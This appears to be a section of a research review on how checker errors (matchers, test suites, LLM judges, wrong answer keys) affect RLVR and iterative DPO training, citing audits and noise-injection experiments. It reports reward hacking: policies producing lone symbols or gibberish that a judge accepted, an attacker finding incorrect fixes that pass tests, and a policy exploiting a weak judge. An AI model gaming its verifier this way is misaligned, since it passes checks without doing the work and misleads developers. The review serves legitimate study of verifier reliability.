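Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives without a second marker by rewriting 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop at the end. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false negative. Four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. At the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, although earlier work had blamed such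 failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the markup language for formulas.

Another of the four configurations crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. If the training code treats a crash as a failed check, each crash has the same effect as a false negative. This matcher also accepted every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerates a relative difference of one part in 10,000. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, so a policy could produce these wrong answers without having learned to exploit the matcher.

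Xin's percentages come from a stress test, and real responses contain far fewer awkward formats. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared four other rule-based settings on real responses in groups of eight. Switching between settings changed the sign of at least one response's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The choice of setting therefore made little difference on these responses, although all four settings can make the same errors.

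### Test suites

Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting incorrect programs, because a finite set of tests can't cover every input. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests for the HumanEval programming problems 80-fold. Measured pass rates fell by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. They also cite a study of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, whose original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were actually wrong, so longer test suites also make errors.

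Larger software tasks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified uses each project's tests to check models' fixes for real bugs. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or on 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures measure how often a deliberate search can find a hole in the tests. They aren't false-positive rates, because a policy that is trying to fix the bug may rarely write a program that exploits such a hole.

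Tests written by a language model can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct solutions. In the same study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference fix.

Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five Lean benchmarks raised 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true.

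### Judges and reward models

Error rates for judging models vary widely. Gupta and Joshi found that one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. Huang and colleagues gave several small judges the answers that a matcher had rejected, together with the stored answers. One judge, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, recognised 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. About one in six of the answers the matcher had rejected was correct, which implies that the judge accepted about 3% of the wrong ones.

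Some judges also accept responses that contain no answer at all. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of text designed to fool a judge. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted single symbols, such as an opening brace, 44% of the time, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 0.4% of the time. The maths version of the 72-billion-parameter model accepted them 19% of the time, so size alone does not prevent these errors. Two xVerify models, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, were the most robust. None of the main types of attack fooled either of them more than about 1% of the time.

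Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested single symbols and stock opening phrases, and some of the same models accepted these empty responses much more often. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them, Llama-3-70B 80.6% and GPT-4o 14.6%. The prompt wording may explain part of the gap for Qwen2.5-72B, because Huang and colleagues' basic prompt told the judge to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings.

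At the start of training, a policy hardly ever writes a lone brace, so these rates add almost nothing to ε. They do show which false positives a policy could exploit.

Reward models can be much stricter. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect responses were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

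The formulas for mislabeled winners and losers show what such rates would do to preference pairs. The table assumes that errors are random:

| Checker | ε | δ | Incorrect winners, α = 0.1 | Incorrect winners, α = 0.5 | Correct losers, α = 0.5 | Reversed pairs, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 78% | 29% | 20% | 5.6% |
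| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 23% | 3% | 29% | 0.9% |

The reward model's error rates add up to almost as much as the judge's, but the reward model reverses about a sixth as many pairs. On hard prompts, even its 2% false-positive rate makes nearly a quarter of winners incorrect.

### Wrong answer keys

A checker can work perfectly and still give the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of marked reasoning steps. In a sample of questions that ask for database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

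Wrong keys are especially harmful to preference pairs because they cause both kinds of error on the same problem. Suppose the stored answer to the clips problem were 96 instead of 72. The matcher would then reject every correct response and accept the wrong answer 96. If a policy usually answered 72 and occasionally 96, nearly all its pairs would be reversed. Random errors rarely coincide this way, so they reverse few pairs.

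The problem yields a pair only if the policy writes 96 at least once. If the policy does so 2% of the time, the chance of at least one 96 is 4% with two samples and 28% with sixteen, so more of these problems yield pairs as the number of samples grows. Pang and colleagues also add the dataset's own solution to the winners. If that solution ends in 96 too, a wrong winner is always available, even if the policy never writes 96.

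In the audits of matchers by Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, the second markers judged whether a response agreed with the stored answer, so a response that matched a wrong stored answer would normally count as correct. The audits were not designed to measure errors in the stored answers, although Xu and colleagues' two models flagged three questions whose stored answers were wrong as a by-product of the check.

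### Right answers from bad reasoning

Rao and colleagues' expert review found that many accepted responses reach the right answer by broken reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what goes wrong in them. Four annotators examined solutions to competition problems by a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained only on whether its final answers were right. They sorted the flaws into six types:

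| Type | What the solution does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Applies an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps to the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
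| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a convenient special case, such as an equilateral triangle | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that doesn't affect the final answer | 15 |

Simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes is an example of numerical coincidence. The answer is right, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. If this solution were the winner in a preference pair, it would teach the policy a method that fails on other problems. The other types aren't all as harmful. A solution that doesn't rule out x = 0 may otherwise be sound, and markers could reasonably disagree about whether to fail it. Such disagreement is another reason estimates of flawed reasoning vary so much.

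Miracle steps may come from memorized answers. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers conclude that the model had probably seen some of the answers in its original training data. It could then give the correct answer after a failed derivation, and a checker that looks only at the answer would reward it.

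Stronger models also produced unsound solutions. Mang and colleagues tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems. The share of unsound solutions ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These shares are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the test included only problems on which the smaller model had used bad reasoning for every correct answer.

### Errors come in clusters

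A checker's errors on different responses to the same problem tend to occur together. The responses come from the same policy and often give the answer in the same form, so a matcher that can't parse one of them will probably fail on the others. Xin sampled eight responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for each of 24,998 maths problems and estimated that the checker's errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). The correlation is 0 if errors are no more alike within a problem than between problems, and 1 if the checker is always either right on all eight responses to a problem or wrong on all eight.

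Under a standard formula from survey statistics, eight responses to the same problem with a correlation of 0.53 have an effective sample size of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7 independent responses. An audit of 8,000 responses, eight from each of 1,000 problems, would therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 1,700 responses from 1,700 different problems.

Xin cautions that the correlation may partly reflect shared difficulty. The correlation pools problems with different error rates, which alone can make it high. For example, if a matcher rejects 60% of responses at random on one problem in ten and makes no errors on the rest, the pooled correlation is 0.57 even though the errors are independent within every problem. Xin also calculated the correlation from the matchers' verdicts against stored answers, and the lack of human labels of correctness makes it harder to separate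 checker errors from difficulty.

Xu and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern, with the same ambiguity. The 226,000 rejected responses came from 95,000 problems. The wrongly rejected ones affected 42% of these problems, but would have affected at least 60% if they had been scattered at random among the rejected responses.

The effect of a formatting error on pair building depends on whether the responses to a problem share the format. Xin found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 for fractions, square roots and intervals. If a matcher can't parse such an answer, it may reject every correct response, so the problem yields no pair unless a wrong answer passes. This can remove many problems from a round. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the matcher found no correct response among eight on 50% of problems. Re-marking the responses with language models reduced this to 35%.

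The correlation was below 0.1 for units written as text and for stray spaces at the end of an answer. In these cases, a matcher is more likely to accept some correct responses to a problem and reject others, which creates preference pairs in which both responses are correct.

In both cases, pairs from additional problems dilute the error better than more pairs from the same problem.

### What a fixed audit cannot show

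An audit measures the checker on one set of responses, but training keeps changing the responses. Huang and colleagues found that matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a larger shift for a verifier with no stored answer. The share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the solutions got stronger. That study compared different models rather than following one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi regard a similar shift for checkers with a stored answer as a hypothesis.

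A more accurate checker does not necessarily produce a better policy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to mark the answers that a matcher had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used the judge as a backup to the matcher in GRPO training. The policy learned to write single symbols or gibberish, which the judge accepted. The policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when the backup was the same judge without fine-tuning.

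Testing a judge with adversarial responses is useful but doesn't establish whether a policy will exploit it during training. In Huang and colleagues' test, the judge without fine-tuning accepted 24% of single-symbol responses, nearly as many as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the exploit. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same judge.

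*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a developer observes during RLVR is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted responses. The pass rate can rise because the policy is solving more problems or because the checker is wrongly accepting more of its responses. Telling the two apart requires independently marking some of the policy's current responses. In iterative DPO, a natural time to do this is after each round's pairs are complete and before training on them begins.

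## Experiments that vary the number of samples per problem

In theory, a larger sampling budget N adds harder problems to the training data, and the winners on those problems are more often incorrect. Researchers have tested this by having people grade winners that appeared after different numbers of attempts. They have also trained models on pairs built with different budgets to see whether the extra errors do harm.

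### A human audit of late winners

Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and marked them with an answer matcher. They grouped the problems by how soon the responses included both a pass and a failure. In the first group, exactly one of the first two responses passed. In the second, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed. Problems where the first two responses both passed belong to no group, so the later groups contain only problems that are hard for the model.

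Three mathematics PhDs re-marked 100 accepted responses from each group. One of them read each response, without knowing which group it came from.

| Attempts until a mixed result | Accepted responses judged unsound | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 20–38% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 26–45% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 39–59% |

The first and last groups differ by 21 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 34, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The 7-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

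Two judging models re-marked 1,000 accepted responses per group and judged a far smaller share unsound than the mathematicians did. The share that Qwen2.5-72B judged unsound still nearly doubled from the first group to the last, as the mathematicians' share did, and its rise is well outside sampling error.

The prompt for the judging models requires a correct conclusion and reasoning that is sound, consistent and sufficient to justify it. A response fails if it skips a nontrivial step or if the marker is not convinced that it is reliable. The mathematicians presumably applied a similar standard.

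A response from Llama-3.1-8B, sampled with N = 16, was accepted despite incoherent reasoning. The problem asks for the integer part a of √2 and for 1/b, where b is the decimal part. The model divides 1 by 0.414, gets 2.42, considers 8/3, writes several lines of disconnected words and then answers 2.414. The response passes because the stored answer is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. The stored answer is also incomplete, because it leaves out a.

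### Harder problems or a weaker check

In the theory, late winners are worse only because the policy's chance of success, α, is lower, but the false-positive rate ε might also rise with difficulty. A long solution to a hard problem has more places for a gap that doesn't change the answer, and under a strict standard any such gap makes the response a false positive.

A constant ε can explain the audit's figures. If difficulty is spread evenly, the theory's formula gives an expected unsound share of kε/(1 + kε), where k is 2, 3 and 5 for the three groups. Setting ε to 19% reproduces the 28% in the first group and predicts 37% and 49% in the other two, almost exactly what the mathematicians found. This is only weak evidence against the rival explanation, because the intervals are wide and real problem sets are rarely spread so evenly. A better test would measure ε directly by sampling new responses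 to the problems in each group and finding what fraction of the unsound ones pass.

Other evidence on how ε varies is mixed. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check responses from Qwen2.5-Math-72B that had correct final answers. The share with flawed reasoning was higher on harder benchmarks. But this is again a share of accepted responses, so a lower α would produce the same pattern. Iyengar gives an example that points the other way, in which language models that check software fixes are more lenient on easy issues.

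### Training with different budgets

Rao and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples per problem. Each of the four rounds used 40,000 randomly drawn problems, with a random passing response as the winner and a random failing one as the loser. Raising the budget from 2 to 16 lowered average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 21.7% to 20.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, raised it from 56.7% to 57.8% for Qwen3-4B, and barely changed it for Qwen3-8B. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, run without its thinking mode, the average rose from 33.7% to 36.3%.

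The first version of the paper, *PACE*, has slightly different scores. It shows how quickly the number of pairs grows with N (average pairs per round in brackets):

| Model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% (5,246) | 20.8% (9,692) | 20.3% (13,224) | 21.1% (16,241) |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% (3,479) | 57.8% (5,127) | 57.8% (8,403) | 58.1% (8,964) |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% (3,403) | 56.5% (6,073) | 56.9% (10,211) | 56.8% (10,543) |

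Rao and colleagues describe an inverse scaling law, in which more sampling gives worse models. Of the four models, only Llama fits that description, and the effect is about one point. Even for Llama, N = 16 does better than N = 8 in the first version.

Differences this small are hard to interpret. One of the five benchmarks, AMC23, has only 40 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. In the first version, Qwen3-8B's score on AMC23 fell from 71.9% at N = 2 to 67.5% at N = 16, while its average on the other four benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 54.1%. The researchers repeated the tests with three random seeds but name only one training seed, so their reported spread probably leaves out variation between training runs.

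Llama's score before training was also surprisingly low, at 29.0% on MATH-500, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues measured 47.4% for the same model on the same benchmark. The prompt, the length limit or the way of extracting answers may explain the gap. If so, part of what Llama learned in these runs may have been how to present an answer, which it could learn as well from a few thousand pairs as from sixteen thousand.

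Sampling and processing time rose from 0.8 seconds per problem at N = 2 to 4.0 seconds at N = 16 for Llama, and from 0.9 to 5.2 seconds for Qwen3-4B. For Llama and Qwen3-8B, about five times as much computation brought no improvement.

### More pairs and worse pairs

A larger N changes both the number of pairs and their quality. The audit and the pair counts for Qwen3-8B give a rough estimate of these changes. If all the pairs added between N = 2 and N = 8 had the unsound shares that the mathematicians found, the overall share of unsound winners would rise from 28% to about 38%, and the number of sound winners would rise from about 2,450 to 6,300 per round. The true increase in the unsound share is probably smaller, because some of the added problems are easy ones that entered only because one of the extra responses failed.

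To separate the quantity of pairs from their quality, Rao and colleagues trained Llama on exactly 5,000 pairs at each budget. Average accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% at every budget. They nevertheless report a regression at N = 16 and attribute it to deceptive winners. The first version of the paper showed a small drop there, with scores of 21.7%, 22.2%, 22.3% and 22.0% as N rose from 2 to 16, but the current figures don't. The result for N = 8 changed by nearly a percentage point between versions, about as much as the whole effect of N on Llama in the main comparison.

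The fixed-size test also suggests a different explanation for Llama's decline. With N = 16, training on 5,000 pairs worked better than training on all of them (about 21.4% against 20.7%). A random subset of the pairs has the same share of unsound winners as the full set, so a higher error share can't explain this difference, but the amount of training might. Each round makes two passes over the data in batches of 128, which is about 80 steps for 5,246 pairs and 250 for 16,241. A longer run on the policy's own responses may overfit even if every label is correct.

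The same confound affects the measurements of how far the policy moved. The measured change rose from 0.0031 at the smallest budget to 0.0071 at the largest, in the direction that Rao and colleagues predicted from the difficulty of the added problems. But in the three larger models, the number of pairs and the number of training steps both grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.1. More steps would probably move the policy further even on problems of equal difficulty.

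Tests outside mathematics are also inconclusive. In the first version, Llama's average on four benchmarks of general reasoning, programming, knowledge and truthfulness was 53.5% before training, 54.8% after training with N = 2 and 54.0% with N = 8. The largest drop from N = 2 to N = 8 was 1.2 points on HumanEval, or two of its 164 problems.

The maths benchmarks, like ARC, are scored only on the final answer, so the policy's reasoning could have become somewhat less sound even though the scores are flat. Repeating the human audit on the trained models would show whether this happened.

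### Pairing the best response with the worst

With a reward model, every problem yields a pair, because one response always scores higher than another. A larger N then changes only which two responses form each pair, not the set of problems or the number of pairs. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, using a single round of DPO on instruction following rather than reasoning.

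One study sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models, and up to 400 from one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A reward model scored the responses. The usual method makes the highest-scoring response the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The study tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions and reports how often an automatic judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, adjusted for length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other models' win rates fluctuated or eventually declined.

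Xiao and colleagues then varied the winner and the loser separately. For each prompt they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and picked the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the highest and lowest. The seven responses give 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on each one. Some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples were:

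| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Lowest score | 42.0% |
| Highest score | μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| Highest score | μ | 48.2% |
| Highest score | μ + 2σ | 28.4% |
| μ + 2σ | Lowest score | 39.4% |
| μ + 2σ | μ − 2σ | 50.7% |

The first two rows have the same prompts, winners and sampling budget, yet changing the loser raised the win rate by seven points. The decline under the usual recipe therefore can't be due mainly to overrated winners, the problem that theories of selection by a noisy score predict. Moving the winner down from the highest score to μ + 2σ made little difference, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the loser. Training on pairs with close scores gave the worst results, probably because the policy had little to learn from them.

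Overfitting could explain the harm from extreme losers. Training loss was lowest when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one, and it fell further as the number of samples grew, but the win rate did not improve accordingly. A very bad loser is easy to tell from the winner, so the policy can lower the loss by learning an obvious difference that has little to do with what makes a good response better than an average one.

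Xiao and colleagues support this with a calculation. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n responses grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and substituting such a gap into the DPO loss leaves almost no gradient. But DPO never uses the reward model's scores after the pairs are formed, and its implicit rewards start at zero for every response, however far apart the scores are. The argument therefore works only if responses whose scores are far apart are also easier for the policy to separate, which the measured losses suggest is true.

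Noise could still explain the fall in win rate. In the simplest model, where noise is independent and normal, a large N makes the order of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses more reliable, so reversed pairs shouldn't become more common. But real scores may have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, in which the lowest of 60 responses is on average only 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. That is barely lower than the recommended loser, yet the win rate had already fallen with 60 samples. The lowest-scoring responses may often be broken or cut off, or they may be reasonable responses that the reward model badly misjudged. Only the misjudged responses are label errors, and checking a sample of these losers by hand would show how common they are.

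Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the loser and the highest-scoring of all n responses as the winner. With this rule, results improved for all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, results rose similarly and then levelled off. On the maths problems of GSM8K, Llama scored 76.9% after training with n = 5 and 77.3% with n = 200, so using more samples did not visibly harm its maths, although it hadn't trained on maths problems specifically.

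The rule doesn't transfer directly to a pass/fail verifier, which gives all failing responses the same score. Rao and colleagues drew their losers at random from the failing responses, so extreme losers can't explain Llama's decline in their experiment.

### Sampling more at test time

Some of the clearest evidence about N comes from experiments without training, in which a system samples many responses and submits one. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, with up to 256 responses per problem. Their human annotators failed responses for missing steps or errors of logic, calculation or concept, but ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer. As N grew, accuracy rose on both the automatic check and the human one, but the gap between them persisted, so extra sampling did not remove the unsound solutions.

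The gap was widest for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N responses has the right answer. On 90 problems from AIME, a high-school competition, automatic pass@N for Qwen2.5-Math-72B was far above the accuracy of the response that a reward model scored highest. The difference was much smaller after the human check. Many of the problems that only pass@N counted as solved therefore had no sound solution among the responses.

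The problems that raise pass@N are also the hard ones that a large sampling budget adds to preference data. The finding agrees with Rao and colleagues' audit, although the models, problems and annotators differed. Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the flawed solutions that people had identified among 453 responses. Even GPT-4o did poorly, which helps explain why the judging models in the audit found so few flawed solutions.

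In one of the flawed solutions, Llama-3.1-70B describes in seven steps how one might solve an AIME problem, without doing any calculation, and then gives the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would rarely succeed. More likely, the published answer was in the model's training text. False positives of this kind depend on which problems appeared in that text, as well as on how hard the problems are.

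A wrong submission can also be worse than no submission. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and submitted the first that passed the original tests. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing earned 0. When an incorrect program lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for an incorrect program was high enough, the best policy was to make no attempts.

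Without such a cost, more attempts don't lower accuracy on a given problem, because they only raise the chance that some response passes. Iyengar also proves that if the system picks at random among accepted responses, the loss from false positives is at most N times the average ε, compared with a verifier that has none. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 10 percentage points at N = 2 and 80 at N = 16, which is too loose to guarantee much. Results are less predictable when the system chooses by score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work in which the average reward of the top-scoring response can stop improving with N when the model rarely produces good responses.

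Preference training resembles the version with a penalty, because a problem that yields no pair does no harm, whereas an incorrect winner may teach the policy something false. If an incorrect winner does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, adding a problem helps only when the chance that its winner is incorrect is below 1/(1 + c), which is 50% if c is 1 and 20% if c is 4. With c = 1, the problems that first passed at the fifth to eighth attempt in Rao and colleagues' audit would be barely worth adding. With c = 4, even those with a mixed result after two attempts would be harmful. None of these studies measured c. It may well be small for winners that reach the right answer with a gap in the reasoning, and larger for winners with a wrong answer.

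Stroebl and colleagues also found that incorrect programs that passed the tests followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct ones. If such programs were chosen as winners in preference pairs, they could teach a model bad style as well as wrong code. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models with imperfect verifiers can't produce good enough data to train competitive reasoning models, but they did not test this by training any models.

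### What each comparison holds fixed

The training experiments differ in what changes along with N:

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Set of problems | Quality of winners and losers | Result of a larger N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, all pairs | Grows | Changes | More unsound winners | Better, worse or flat, depending on the model |
| Rao and colleagues, 5,000 pairs | Fixed | Changes | More unsound winners | Flat |
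| Xiao and colleagues, best against worst | Fixed | Fixed | Both more extreme | Usually worse at large N |
| Xiao and colleagues, best of n against worst of 5 | Fixed | Fixed | Only winners more extreme | Mostly better |

None of these designs varies label error alone. In the fixed-size test, the N = 16 data contain more unsound winners but also more hard problems, which may be more useful to learn from. The flat result could mean that neither matters much at this scale or that the two effects cancel out.

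A more direct test would start from the pairs built with N = 16 and have people label each winner as sound or unsound. For each problem with both a sound and an unsound passing response, one dataset would use the sound response and another the unsound one, with the same loser in both. The two datasets would have the same problems, size and sampling budget, so any difference between the trained models would come from the winners. The main difficulty is that the hardest problems often have only one passing response, so the comparison would omit many of the cases where errors are most common.

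## Experiments that add known errors to the reward

An audit measures how often a checker errs, but not how those errors affect a model trained on its rewards. To measure that effect, researchers choose tasks that have an accurate checker, such as arithmetic. They train one policy on the checker's rewards and another on rewards with known errors added, then score both policies with the accurate checker. The gap between the two scores measures how much the errors harmed training.

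Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close relative, so they are only indirect evidence about iterative DPO. An important difference is that many of them draw fresh errors each time the policy attempts a problem, whereas an error in DPO stays in the dataset for the whole round.

### Why random errors shrink the signal

If errors are random, a correct response passes with probability 1 − δ and an incorrect one with probability ε. The gap between their average rewards is

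J = (1 − δ) − ε = 1 − ε − δ

J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect responses equally often, and negative for one that passes incorrect responses more often. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any reward that correct and incorrect responses share, so the policy can learn about correctness only from the gap J.

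If ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.2, so J is 0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, this is about 0.5 with or without the errors, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses falls from 2 to about 1. On a harder problem that the policy solves one time in ten, the errors also raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.43. The gap there falls from 3.3 to 1.2, a loss of about two thirds of the signal, compared with half on the easier problem.

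The same factor, J, appears in preference pairs. Two randomly drawn responses to a problem form a sound pair, with a correct winner and an incorrect loser, with probability 2α(1 − α)(1 − δ)(1 − ε), and a reversed pair with probability 2α(1 − α)δε. The difference is 2α(1 − α)J. At the start of a round, when DPO gives every pair the same weight, the net push towards correct solutions is therefore proportional to J.

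Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole GRPO run. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of an incorrect response to a problem changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, p drifts, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

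That estimate is too low for the end of training. Solving the equation for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, starting at 50% incorrect, gives about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier to reach 10% incorrect, and about five times as many to reach 1%. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the policy improves, and dividing by it keeps the updates large. False negatives keep the standard deviation high, so the updates become smaller.

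Real runs also stop before the limit. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems and found that, as predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But at J = 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. They add that with a KL penalty the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training need not close the gap. DPO has such a penalty within each round, so it is doubtful that "rate, not fate" applies to it.

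### How much random error a policy tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems from MBPP. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for all 16 responses to a problem with probability p, drawing anew each time the problem came up. They scored the policy on 90 other problems, averaging two fixed points late in training:

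| Inverted groups | Average score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The untrained model scored 48.7%. The losses at error rates up to 30% look small, but the intervals are wide enough to include losses of several points, and Plesner and colleagues say the results do not establish a safe error rate. They also kept a fixed penalty for responses without a code block, which the added errors did not affect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer in the right format.

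Inverting the results of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if each group is inverted with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one and keeps the correct sign when p is below one half. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of single responses instead of 10% of whole groups, Qwen3 8B finished at 86.3% rather than 88.3%, and GLM4 9B at 83.5% rather than 89.5%. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

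A likely reason is that single errors create differences in reward between equally correct responses. If all 16 responses are correct, inverting the whole group leaves their rewards equal, and GRPO gives no training signal. If the verifier wrongly fails one of them, that response gets an advantage of −3.9. In preference training, the same error would create pairs in which the rejected response is correct, from a problem that should have produced no pairs. Real verifiers make single errors of this kind, so the results from inverting whole groups probably understate how much the same error rate would harm DPO.

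*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but the paper's current version explains why this cannot show which kind of error is worse. A false-positive event made every failing test in the group pass, and a false-negative event made every passing test fail. Either event alone gives all responses the same reward and removes the training signal, while both together reverse it. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the signal unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advising developers to favour precision over recall, but this experiment cannot support that advice.

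Two runs replaced the tests with a judging model. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4%, and the true score then fell while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. This suggests that the policy learned to exploit the smaller judge, but Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge and did not identify an exploit.

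Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported even greater tolerance in mathematics. They flipped the rewards for a random share of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. Gupta and Joshi report MATH-500 scores of 4.8% before training, 75.9% after clean training and 72.0% after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. The model did not learn when rewards were flipped for 50% of questions.

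This result is limited evidence about the effect of noisy marks. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers, and the model's accuracy still peaked above 70%. Most of the rise from 4.8% evidently required no information about correctness, so the improvement in the run with 40% flips may have required little.

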